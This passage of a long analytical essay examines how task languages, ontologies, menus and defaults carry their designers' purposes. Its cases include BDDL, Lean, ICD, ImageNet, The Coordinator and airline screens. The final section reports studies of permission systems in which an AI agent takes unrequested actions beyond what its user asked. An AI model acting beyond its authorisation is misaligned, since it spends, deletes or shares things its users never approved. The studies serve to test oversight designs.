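   (once (agent_holds ?ball))
   (hold (and (in_motion ?ball) (not (agent_holds ?ball))))
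   (once (and (in ?bin ?ball) (not (in_motion ?ball)))))
```

The player holds the ball, then the ball moves without anyone holding it, and then it lies still in the bin. The language has roughly two dozen predicates. The most common in the 98 games are "agent holds" (327 uses), "in motion" (312), "on" (165) and "in" (121). None of them refers to fun, difficulty or fairness, although the games were presumably meant to be fun. Of the object types, "building" comes closest to a human purpose, because it stands for whatever structure the player has built.

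The study's design partly explains this result, which looks like strong evidence against the thesis. Every game was for one player, so nobody needed a word for cheating or taking turns. Davidson and colleagues also excluded participants whose games required too much subjectivity or interpretation, and those games were the most likely to need words like "nice". They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program. So the study shows that people can state many enjoyable games without words about people, but it doesn't show the same for goals in general.

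A later part of the study also suggests that the programs contain information about what people enjoy. The researchers trained a scoring function to tell the 98 games from copies with randomly altered parts. The function is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's length and whether the game's scoring has anything to do with the play. They didn't train it on anyone's opinion of a game. They then asked 100 new participants to rate a mixture of the original games and new ones that a computer had generated using the function. Games with higher scores tended to get higher ratings for fun and for seeming human-made, and lower ratings for creativity.

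The function therefore captured something about human enjoyment from programs about balls, blocks and bins. But people had chosen its 89 features, and some of these used recordings of participants in the room to estimate which events were physically possible. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that the function simply favours the most typical games, most of which involve throwing.

### Protein structures

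Protein structure prediction, the task that AlphaFold performs, needs even fewer words about people. The input is the sequence of amino acids in a protein, and the output is a position for each atom. In CASP, a regular blind test of such predictions, judges compare them with structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. One of the main scores is

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

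Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within *d* ångströms of its measured position, after the judges have lined up the two structures as well as they can. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If the four percentages are 50, 75, 90 and 100, the score is about 79.

People chose the distances 1, 2, 4 and 8, and could have chosen others. But the formula doesn't depend on what anyone wants from a protein, so the meaning claim fails for this task.

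People also choose the proteins. Laboratories have measured far more structures from humans and from organisms that make us ill than from deep-sea worms. There are 20 common amino acids, so a request for the structure of a human protein 1,000 amino acids long contains up to $1{,}000 \times \log_2 20$, or about 4,300 bits. That is nearly as many as in the rewritten coolant request, but these bits describe a molecule in the human body and would hardly help anyone predict what a person will say or do.

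Besides the structure, a company that wants a medicine has to ask for a molecule that binds to the protein and is safe to swallow. It then has the same problem with "safe" as the engineer has with her trucks.

### Proofs in Lean

Lean, which Lorell used to check his proof about natural latents, is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. The following statement says that however large a number *n* you pick, there is a prime number at least as large, so the primes never run out:

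```
theorem endless_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

"Prime" has a short definition in terms of multiplication. A proof follows the statement, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed rules. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. A proof is complete if it passes the kernel, contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms of its own. Such proofs support the mechanical reading of "complete" better than the synthesis route does, since that route needed a catalogue of chemicals for sale. Quartz (2026) reports that the files for ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 contained no "sorry", which a reader could confirm without being a mathematician.

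Some definitions in Lean were chosen for the convenience of its users. In its main library, dividing by zero gives zero, and for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, 2 − 3 is also 0, so that authors don't have to prove that every calculation makes sense. A careless author can therefore state a different theorem from the one she intended, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a person still has to read the formal statement. We can learn something from these conventions about how mathematicians like to work, but very little about what people want outside mathematics.

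The choice of problems reveals more about human purposes. OpenAI picked the ten August problems because they had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", as quoted in Willison (2026), *1st August 2026*. Nobody could work out this fact about mathematicians' careers from the problem statements. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, some of the results settled two numbered problems by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of questions for others and offered cash for some of the answers.

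On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Lean has no test for significance, so people judged it another way.

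Many of these manuscripts had not been mechanically checked even for completeness. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. The kernel can certify that a proof has no gaps, but a reader may still want more steps, just as a beginner needs more instructions than a professional chemist to purify a product.

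Among existing task languages, those for proof checking, such as Lean, are the best counterexample to the thesis. Mathematicians consider the tasks worthwhile, and a machine can apply the vocabulary correctly without any information about people. An outsider who read Lean's definitions would learn almost nothing about what harms people or what they need in winter. But Lean would stop being a counterexample if someone used it to define words such as "safe", as they could with any general-purpose programming language.

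### What reading a vocabulary can settle

Inspection works best for testing the origin claim. The documents behind BDDL trace its vocabulary from the survey to the last noun, and they clearly show that people chose the words for their own purposes. People also chose Lean's definitions, though often for reasons internal to mathematics.

The result for the meaning claim depends on which definition one reads. Jars got onto the list of openable things through a question about what somebody designed them to do, but the simulator tests whether a jar is open by checking a joint. Both definitions are reasonable, and the physical test is enough for objects already on the list. If the researchers add a new kind of object, though, someone has to answer the design question again, much as someone had to help the warehouse machine when the duckbill valve arrived.

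The information claim is harder to check by reading. If someone replaced every name in BDDL with a code, so that "cooked" became P17 and "chicken leg" became K204, an English speaker would find almost nothing human in the vocabulary, but the simulator would run as before. It would still contain the 74 degrees, the list of openable objects and a thousand goals. So the number of human-sounding words in a language mostly measures what an English speaker can recognise, not what the machine contains.

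Counting bits gives only an upper limit on how much a choice of tasks can reveal. The choice of BEHAVIOR's 1,000 activities from 2,090 can reveal at most about 2,080 bits. If OpenAI had picked its 4,000 mathematics problems from a list of a million, the choice could have revealed up to about 37,600 bits, but most of these would concern which theorems mathematicians find interesting. The BEHAVIOR bits concern what people are tired of doing at home, so someone who wants a machine to know little about people might worry about them more.

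An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give the coded version of BDDL to a learning system that has never seen human text, hide the goals of a hundred activities, and have it predict each goal from the activity's starting conditions. It might well predict that people want mould removed and brushes on shelves, even with no information about what mould or a brush is. But a system can rule out some goals as physically impossible, so the researchers would also have to test it on goals generated at random from the same codes to find out how much of its success came from information about people.

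## Engineered ontologies and the uses they were built for

The designers of household-robot benchmarks had to decide which kinds of things their simulators would represent. Builders of medical and scientific databases make similar decisions on a much larger scale, and they disagree about whether they are describing the world or serving their users. Some of their ontologies are old enough that other people have tried to use them for other purposes.

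### Quine's test for what a sentence says exists

*On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) gives a test for which things a theory is committed to. You rewrite the theory's statements with logical variables, which work like the word "something". The theory is committed to exactly the things the variables must be able to refer to for the statements to be true. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but not a further thing called whiteness. "Some species can interbreed" requires species, unless someone can rephrase it to mention only animals.

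The engineer's request for a coolant can succeed only if this sentence is true, where ∃*x* means "there is something, *x*, such that":

$$\exists x\,(\text{coolant}(x) \wedge \text{useful}(x,-40) \wedge \text{safe}(x))$$

By Quine's test, the sentence commits her to at least one substance but not to usefulness, safety or people. Suppose she now replaces "safe" with the condition that some mechanic has handled the liquid without injury:

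$$\exists x\,\exists p\,(\text{coolant}(x) \wedge \text{useful}(x,-40) \wedge \text{mechanic}(p) \wedge \text{handled}(p,x) \wedge \neg\text{injured}(p,x))$$

This sentence can't be true unless there is a mechanic. A predicate's reference to people may therefore become visible only when someone writes out its definition. Sometimes even the definition doesn't require people to exist. "*x* injures nobody who touches it" would be true on an uninhabited planet, although a machine on Earth couldn't apply it without information about what injures people. Quine's test identifies what has to exist for a sentence to be true, so it can miss much of what the meaning claim and the information claim are about.

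Quine separated what a theory says there is from what there really is. To decide what there really is, he recommended the simplest scheme that fits our experience, but he admitted that there is more than one kind of simplicity. Schemes of momentary sensations and of physical objects are each simple in their own way. He wanted people to develop both, and the last sentence of his essay connects the choice of viewpoint to "our various interests and purposes".

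### Gruber's definition

Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of some part of the world that people want to represent for a purpose. Gruber wanted programs by different teams to be able to exchange information, and he advised designers to make only the claims about the world, and define only the terms, that the exchange requires. For example, two hospitals that share records have to agree on what a patient is, but not on what causes asthma.

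He illustrated his advice with the concept of a physical quantity, such as 3 metres. His first definition required a number, stored to a particular precision, and one of seven standard units. He rejected it because the precision is a detail of how computers store numbers, and because sharing engineering models gives no reason to prefer one set of units. His second definition requires only a magnitude and a unit of measure, so other people can add feet or vectors without changing it.

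Gruber accepted that a social situation may be the reason for defining a concept, but he wanted the definition to be independent of social context. In this report's terms, he accepted the origin claim and advised designers to make the meaning claim false. Designers can follow that advice for "physical quantity", but it is harder to follow for "tolerable risk", which ISO/IEC's guide defines by the current values of society, because a definition that left out society would define a different concept.

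Purposes can also affect how a designer represents a single fact. *Bias in ontologies* (Keet, 2021) gives three ways to record that a Covid patient is on a ventilator. A designer who wants other people to reuse the ontology might make ventilation a kind of treatment in which patients participate. Someone building a fast database might give each patient a yes-or-no field. A librarian who tags articles needs only a term with a list of synonyms, such as "ventilator support". All three are accurate, but by Quine's test only the first commits its users to the existence of treatments. A doctor using the yes-or-no field has no treatment to attach a starting date to.

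### Whether ontologies describe reality

Gruber proposed to judge ontologies by their purpose rather than by "naturalness or Truth". The philosopher Barry Smith has long argued for something closer to truth. Smith and Ceusters, in *Ontological realism* (2010), hold that a scientific ontology should represent the types of thing that exist, as science describes them. Their argument is mainly practical:

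1. Groups that each build an ontology for their own use end up with data that nobody else can combine.
2. If ontologies describe concepts, the choice is unlimited. Anyone with the concepts "nausea" and "vomiting" also has "nausea or vomiting" and "neither", and different groups will select different ones.
3. Types do not multiply in this way. There are flies and there are music boxes, but no type "fly or music box".
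4. So groups that restrict themselves to the types in settled science are more likely to agree.

According to Smith and Ceusters, "electron", "planet" and "death" name types, but "organism belonging to the King of Spain" does not. Lewis used natural properties to deal with arbitrary groupings in much the same way. Smith and Ceusters admit they have no recipe for recognising a type and leave the decision to scientists. "Planet" is an awkward example because in 2006 astronomers voted for a definition that excluded Pluto.

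The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is a short list of very general categories, such as quality, process, function and role, under which specialists place their own terms. About 75 life-science projects were using it in 2010. *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024) reports that more than 600 open-source projects use it, and that it is an international standard and the baseline ontology for American defence and intelligence agencies.

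A realist can build an ontology of zebrafish anatomy but not of unicorn anatomy, as *What is an Ontology?* (2018) explains. It also defines correctness for a realist. Let $P$ be the set of statements that an ontology makes about a real domain $D$. The ontology is correct if

$$P \subseteq s \quad \text{for every state of affairs } s \in D$$

An ontology is correct only if everything it states is true however things in the domain turn out. Many ontologies of the same domain can meet this requirement. For example, one could sort the fish in a lake by species and another by whether they weigh more than a kilogram. Correctness limits what designers may say with their categories, but it doesn't determine which categories they should use.

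BFO's rule that every class must have real instances drew a different objection. Dumontier and Hoehndorf argue in *Realism for scientific ontologies* (2010) that the rule stops scientists from communicating their theories clearly. Physicists needed a word for the Higgs boson long before they announced its discovery in 2012. Engineers who write task specifications need such words even more, since they may be asking for a coolant that nobody has made yet.

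Gary Merrill, who has worked on medical vocabularies, thought that many of Smith and Ceusters's criticisms of older systems were right but did not depend on realism. In *Ontology, Ontologies, and Science*, Merrill (2011) wants philosophers to help scientists with particular problems instead of first supplying a theory of existence. He describes a dispute in 2008 over the OBO Foundry, a library of approved biomedical ontologies. Its organisers proposed to accept only one ontology for each domain and to have any later rival merge with it. The participants could not agree on what merging meant, how to tell when two ontologies overlapped, or what made one better than another.

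Bateman (1992), in *The Theoretical Status of Ontologies in Natural Language Processing*, had already argued that people must decide what a body of knowledge is for before they can organise it well. His example was Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense, initially planned to have ten million entries. Its builders classified concepts by the inferences each concept allowed, but apparently never stated which inferences mattered. Bateman found the general part of their ontology shallow and rather tangled.

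The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Smith and Ceusters concede that an opponent of realism can treat all talk of types as shorthand for what scientists believe or say and still get the full practical benefit of their method. Realism also allows a vocabulary to include people, because people are part of reality. In BFO, a thing has a role because of its circumstances, not because of what it is made of. "Coolant" could be a role of ethylene glycol, and a correct definition would probably mention what somebody does with the liquid.

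### Dupré's middle position

The philosopher John Dupré combined the two views in a 1981 article and in his book *The Disorder of Things* (1993). He thinks that the world contains many real divisions and that people's interests select among them. He called this position "promiscuous realism". Botanists at the time put onions and garlic in the lily family because of similarities between the plants. A cook has no use for that family, which then also included the poisonous lily of the valley. The cook's grouping is just as real, because onions and garlic do taste alike. (Botanists have since moved them to another family, and cooks have carried on as before.)

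*Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology* (2015) claims that which scientific theory is best depends partly on our goals, so two theories of the same domain could each be best for some goal while disagreeing about what exists. This is a stronger claim than Dupré's, which doesn't require such conflicts because an onion can belong to both the botanist's group and the cook's group.

If he is right, people with new purposes should be able to keep a category when the division it marks also matters to them, and should otherwise want a different division, which may be equally real.

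### The International Classification of Diseases

In 1893 the International Statistical Institute adopted a list of causes of death drawn up by Jacques Bertillon, the head of statistics for the city of Paris. Officials could use it to compare causes of death between countries. The World Health Organization took the list over in 1948 and added illnesses that people survive. The eleventh revision came into effect in 2022. Hospitals and insurers now also use versions of the classification for billing.

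Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star tell the history of the International Classification of Diseases in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They emphasise the practical needs of the people who collected the figures and observe that the classification describes accidents in industrial countries in more detail than accidents elsewhere. The tenth revision, for example, has 20 categories for falls, including falls from beds, chairs, ladders and playground equipment, but puts venomous snakes and venomous lizards in a single category. Neglect doesn't fully explain this imbalance, since WHO estimates that falls kill at least five times as many people as snakebites do.

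A clinic deciding which antivenoms to buy needs to know the kind of snake, so that one category isn't enough. The American version, which doctors use for treatment and billing, has separate venom codes for rattlesnakes, coral snakes and cobras. A statistician can still add these up to get a total for snakes. In this case, a user with another purpose could keep the original category and divide it further.

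The International Classification of Diseases listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until its tenth revision, which WHO's member states approved in 1990. A researcher who only wanted to count gay people could have kept the category, but calling it a disorder expressed a judgment that many people rejected.

Changing a diagnostic threshold can also move people in or out of a category. Keet reports that, in the same data, more people met the definition of alcohol use disorder in the fifth edition of the American manual of mental disorders than in the fourth. This was mainly because the fifth edition listed more criteria and required people to meet fewer of them. How much people drink is a fact about them, but someone has to decide how much trouble with drinking counts as a disorder.

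### The Gene Ontology

Biologists who ran databases on fruit flies, yeast and mice created the Gene Ontology at the end of the 1990s. Each database had its own way of describing what genes do, so nobody could easily search all three. The ontology's three parts describe where gene products, which are mostly proteins, are in the cell, what they do there, and which larger processes they contribute to.

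The ontology's curators accept a term only if experiments have shown at least one real instance. "Retinol dehydrogenase activity" is the ability to carry out this reaction:

retinol + NAD⁺ = retinal + NADH + H⁺

Retinol is a form of vitamin A, so the reaction matters to people who study eyesight. A doctor, a vet and a fish farmer could all use the term, because its definition mentions only chemicals. The curators dropped the term "unlocalized protein complex", which described what biologists did not know about a complex rather than the complex itself.

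The Gene Ontology's purpose is easier to see in what it omits. Its guidelines gave "oncogenesis", the formation of a cancer, as an example of an unacceptable term, because causing cancer is not the normal function of any gene. A cancer researcher could keep nearly all the existing categories but would need to add others. The Gene Ontology is the best case for the realists, but even here people had to choose which organisms to begin with, and flies, yeast and mice were convenient to keep in laboratories.

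### The people in ImageNet

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985 to organise English words by meaning. In 2009 computer scientists used its nouns for a different purpose, to label photographs in ImageNet, a database for training programs to recognise images. A dictionary should include insults because people use them, but ImageNet applied some of WordNet's insults to pictures of strangers.

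In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, some of whom had helped create ImageNet, audited its 2,832 categories under "person". They marked categories as unsafe if the words were offensive in themselves, such as racial slurs, or sensitive in some contexts, such as words for sexual orientation. They then asked online workers how easily they could picture each remaining category. "Philanthropist" is hard to picture, for example, because giving money away doesn't change how someone looks.

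| Result of the audit | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 |

The lexicographers could keep all 2,832 categories, but people who wanted to label photographs could keep only 158, or about 6 per cent. Dupré's account fits "philanthropist" well, because people who give money away really do differ from people who don't, even though a camera can't record the difference. It fits slurs less well, because a slur may apply to a real group, but the contempt it expresses doesn't match a real division in the world.

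Small groups of people made these judgments, and others might have set the boundaries differently. That would probably change the exact counts more than the general result.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

Case histories are good evidence about causes, because documents often record who wanted a category and why. One clear case is enough to refute the view that categories never depend on purposes. But three cases can't show how many categories depend on them, especially when people choose the cases for being striking. Hardly anyone would write a history of an ordinary category like "fracture of the femur", which a surgeon, an insurer and a statistician could all use.

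The ImageNet audit avoids part of this problem because it covers every category under "person" instead of a few memorable ones. But these make up only about 13 per cent of ImageNet's categories, and one would expect them to have the most problems, so the result may not apply to other categories, such as mushrooms or bridges.

It is also hard to tell whether people keep a category because it suits them or because it is hard to change. Smith and Ceusters compare the Gene Ontology to the American interstate highway system and say the ontology holds its privileged position partly because it came first. Builders of later ontologies have to make their work fit with it. Similarly, statisticians who want to compare this year's deaths with last year's have a good reason to keep an old disease category, even a poor one.

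A fairer study would draw perhaps a hundred categories at random from each system. Researchers could then describe a new purpose to several specialists and ask which categories the specialists would keep if changing them took no effort.

### Axioms, labels and language models

An ontology usually contains both logical statements, called axioms, and ordinary words that explain them. In *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025) argue that the axioms would probably be unintelligible without the words. In their example, an axiom in an ontology of fruit states that everything in the term coded OID_02 also belongs to OID_01. The same axiom could be about valves and metal objects, so the ontology's author gives OID_02 the label "apricot" and the definition "a fruit of the tree *Prunus armeniaca*".

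A reader may still misunderstand, for instance by assuming that only ripe fruit counts as apricots. Adding definitions helps only up to a point, because each one uses further terms, and eventually the chain either returns to where it started or reaches a term nobody has defined. Fabry and colleagues propose that authors mark which statements fix a term's meaning and which report facts about the world, and that they state whether each condition is necessary, sufficient or both. This would make disagreements easier to find, but someone would still have to understand the words in the definitions.

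Language models can now draft ontologies. Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues tested this in *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models short stories about users and "competency questions" that the finished ontology must be able to answer. The benchmark had 100 such questions from ten ontologies. OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) produced better drafts than novice engineers did, although it made some common mistakes and the quality varied. People still supplied the purpose by writing the questions. A model asked only to "write an ontology of coolants" has to guess what the ontology is for, presumably from what people have written about coolants.

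An earlier experiment suggests that models can rely heavily on familiar words. In *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?* (2024), Mai, Chu and Paulheim replaced real terms with gibberish and asked models to work out how the terms were related. Without further training, the models did not reason consistently about the invented words. Training the models on examples improved their results, even for words they had never seen.

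If a model drafted the coolant ontology and a designer replaced the labels with codes before giving it to a chemistry system, the draft would still contain the model's choice of categories. BDDL would likewise still contain its designers' choices if its labels were replaced with codes.

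## How menus, forms and defaults carry their designers' values

Few people write ontologies, but almost everyone fills in forms and chooses from menus. A menu is a task language in which users can only choose from options that someone else has written.

Suppose the laboratory that makes coolants replaces its template with an online form. The staff can test 1,000 properties of a liquid, and the form has a drop-down list of eight, from which the customer picks the one that matters most to her. If all eight are equally likely, her choice conveys $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The person who designed the form chose those eight from 1,000, which could convey

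$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{8} \approx 64 \text{ bits}$$

The designer also put the options in order and preselected one of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which 8 of the 1,000 properties to list | designer | 64.4 |
| What order to list them in | designer | 15.3 |
| Which one to preselect | designer | 3.0 |
| Which one to pick | customer | 3.0 |

The designer's decisions contain almost 83 bits of information, so a customer would have to use the form 28 times before her choices could convey more. Like the earlier bound on how much can be learned from a specification, these figures are only upper limits. An alphabetical order conveys nothing about anyone's values, and the designer may have left out a property only because the test for it is slow.

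The form also limits what customers can ask for. If "harmless to fish" isn't on the list, a customer who fishes in the river behind her garage can't request it. An "other" box would help her, but then a person or program would have to understand what she typed.

### The Coordinator

In the 1980s Fernando Flores and Terry Winograd designed The Coordinator, an office program that looked like electronic mail but had no general command for writing a new message. Instead, users had to say what kind of action each message performed. The design drew on speech act theory, which holds that people perform actions, such as promising or apologising, by speaking.

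Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988), in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, describe how this worked. A user who wanted something from a colleague chose "Request". The program displayed "What is your request?", and after the user had typed the message, it prompted for the dates by which he wanted a reply and a result. The colleague then answered from this menu:

| About the conversation | About the request |
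|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Promise |
| Free-form | Counter-offer |
| Commit-to-commit | Decline |
| Interim-report | Report-completion |

"Commit-to-commit" meant promising to say by a certain date whether one would promise. The menu had eight items, so choosing one conveyed at most 3 bits. Once the colleague had promised, his next menu had only five items and no longer included "Decline", though he could still cancel.

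*A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) explains that the program generated these menus from a diagram of the states a conversation can be in and the moves between them. With this diagram and the dates, the program could list every promise due on Thursday without processing the text of any messages. Flores and colleagues write that the system "makes no attempt to interpret this text". Two people who often had lunch together could send a request that said only "Noon?"

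The labels changed what people could say to each other. A user could no longer drop a hint and wait to see whether his colleague treated it as a request. If he sent a "free-form" message instead of choosing "Request", the colleague might conclude that he wasn't asking for anything. Flores and colleagues acknowledged this effect and said they meant the program to improve how organisations worked, partly by coaching users to notice their own requests and promises. They also wrote that "all design embodies an ontology", so the origin claim is true of The Coordinator by its designers' own account.

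The telephone company Pacific Bell tried the program with employees in several places. According to *A case study of CSCW in a dispersed organization* (1988), the group was not convinced that the benefits were worth the effort of learning it, and the program needed more flexible terminology. *Computer Support* (1990) reports that 15 employees took part and that many disliked the structured use of language. It attributes the problem to the amount of training needed, which was a four-hour course and at least two more hours of individual help for each employee. A trial with 15 people in one company can't show whether the categories were wrong or merely unfamiliar.

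### Suchman's criticism and Winograd's reply

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought that the categories themselves were the problem. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, which a journal published in revised form the next year, argues roughly as follows:

1. People use categories to control one another. The sociologist Harvey Sacks studied teenagers who called themselves "hotrodders". Adults had classed them as teenagers, but the hotrodders decided for themselves who counted as one and how a hotrodder should behave.
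2. What a speaker means often takes shape during a conversation, as the listener responds. The Coordinator requires the speaker to choose a label before that happens.
3. The labels produce a record that members of an organisation can use to hold one another to account.
4. So a program that its designers present as a way to communicate clearly also imposes discipline on the people who use it.

She supported the last step with an admission by Flores and colleagues that The Coordinator worked best where authority was stable and users felt confident about their own power. She concluded that it was a tool for reproducing "an established social order".

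Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, putting money in when he sold something and taking it out when he bought something. This worked with one or two employees, but as the business grew he needed written accounts. If every firm invented its own bookkeeping, no firm could match its accounts against another's. Winograd argued that shared categories of request and promise make coordination possible in the same way, especially among thousands of people who never meet. He denied that speech act theory was meant to explain everything people do when they talk.

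He also agreed with part of the criticism. Explicit labels suited engineers managing changes to a product better than they suited researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. Designers needed help from the people whose work they were describing, and it was dangerous to think that any set of labels captured everything that mattered to those people.

Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, replied that she was asking who defined the categories and for whom, not objecting to categories as such. In her view, The Coordinator's categories reflected managers' ideas of what was wrong with offices, and its designers had presented those ideas as universal.

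Winograd is right that a shared category, such as those in bookkeeping, can benefit everyone who uses it. But even in his story, part of the pressure for written accounts came from the tax authorities, who wanted more than his grandfather's memory of what money had come in and gone out. Suchman's evidence about managers is weaker because, as she said herself, she had analysed what the designers wrote and had not studied the program in use. Neither of them disputed the claim about where categories come from, since people also chose bookkeeping's categories for a purpose.

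### Airline screens and three kinds of bias

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", which gives a more general account of how designers' values get into software. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. Their opening example is the software that travel agents used in the 1980s to find flights. The two leading systems were American Airlines' Sabre and United Airlines' Apollo.

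Both systems ranked a journey higher if one airline flew every part of it. A passenger going from Phoenix to London had to change planes in New York. If she took American to New York, the screen listed American's London flight above an equally good one by British Airways. Each screen showed only two to five flights, and travel agents made about 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen.

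Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes or institutions that predate the system, such as an airline's wish to sell its own tickets. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or the method. Because the screens were small, a flight ranked sixth did not fit on the first page, even if it was only slightly worse than the top-ranked flight. Emergent bias appears after people start using a system, when the users or their circumstances change. For example, if travellers had begun to book for themselves on the same screens, those who did not know there were more pages would have been worse off than an experienced agent.

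Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, told Congress that the airline had built its Sabre reservation system to display its own flights first and so sell more tickets. In 1984 the US government issued rules against biased displays.

Nobody could have worked this out from the ranking rule alone. Passengers also have a reason to prefer flying with a single airline, since a missed connection is then easier to sort out, so a designer might choose the same rule to help passengers or to take British Airways' customers. The choice of a rule can therefore depend heavily on its designer's values without revealing them.

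### How much defaults matter

Designers can also influence people through defaults, without removing options or hiding them on a second screen. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Everyone had the same two options, but each group's form started from a different default.

| Default | Share who chose to be donors |
|---|---|
| Not a donor | 42% |
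| Donor | 82% |
| None, so people had to choose | 79% |

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12 per cent were organ donors, compared with 99.98 per cent in Austria, where people had to object. The Austrian figure includes everyone who never filled in a form, so it is weak evidence of how many Austrians wanted to donate. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donations by about 16 per cent, much less than the difference in registrations.

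A meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where Cohen's *d* measures a difference in units of the typical spread between people. If half of people would choose an option without a default, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly three-quarters. The effect varied a great deal, and in two studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults tended to have larger effects when people took them as recommendations, which suggests that some users infer from a form what its designer thinks they should do.

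Researchers are more likely to publish a study if it finds an effect, so an average of published studies can overstate the effect. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined over 400 results on defaults and other "nudges" and found an average effect of 0.43. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the average fell to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. An effect of 0.12 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 per cent to only about 55.

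These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, and Maier and colleagues didn't estimate defaults separately. Their result doesn't refute the large effects found in particular studies, and it is inconclusive about structural changes. But it does mean nobody should use 0.68 to predict the effect of a new default.

When a default does sway users, their choices reveal less about them. Suppose nine in ten customers leave the preselected property on the laboratory's form alone, and the rest divide evenly among the other seven. Each choice then conveys about 0.75 bits on average, instead of the 3 bits it would convey if all eight were equally popular. Someone who studied the orders would see the same property in most of them and might conclude that customers cared about it most, when the designer had only preselected it.

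### Permission menus for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as an email account or a payment service. Users can type whatever they like to it, but many products and proposals use menus to set what it may do without asking permission.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and tries out five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some proposals have a fixed menu, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Six let people write their rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from context without asking the user for any. None fully combines low user effort, formally precise rules and reliable enforcement.

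The companies' choices also differed. Claude and Codex asked the user for approval by default, though they also appeared to have a model review some actions. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. They tested these products in May and June 2026, and companies can change their defaults quickly.

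Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether menus of rules protect people. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another had a model review them. The third group set one rule in advance, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four categories:

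- spend money
- send or publish information
- delete something
- access private information

The group with rules blocked fewer of the seven unrequested actions. The difference was 20.1 percentage points compared with approving each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points compared with the model's review (3.2 to 25.8). The rules reduced average interruptions from 18.0 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

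Participants mostly used the menu to put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A choice among three options can convey up to 1.6 bits, but because "ask" was so common, the average here was at most about 0.9. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The study compares three whole designs, so it can't show which feature made the difference. It also counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant was happy to approve it. Some of the 133 approvals may have been careless, but others may have come from people who thought the agent had a good idea. Yan's measure of protection therefore includes a judgment about what a user has authorised, which the participants might not have shared.

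Five of the 18 actions fell outside Yan's four categories, so they ran automatically and participants could not make rules about them. Even an action inside a category may need a more specific rule. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked people to imagine training a future personal assistant. For each piece of data and each app, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied until the assistant asked again. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the study had 203 American participants, and few questions got the same answer from everyone. The same person might share her location with one app but not with another, so a single rule for "access private information" would often be wrong for her.

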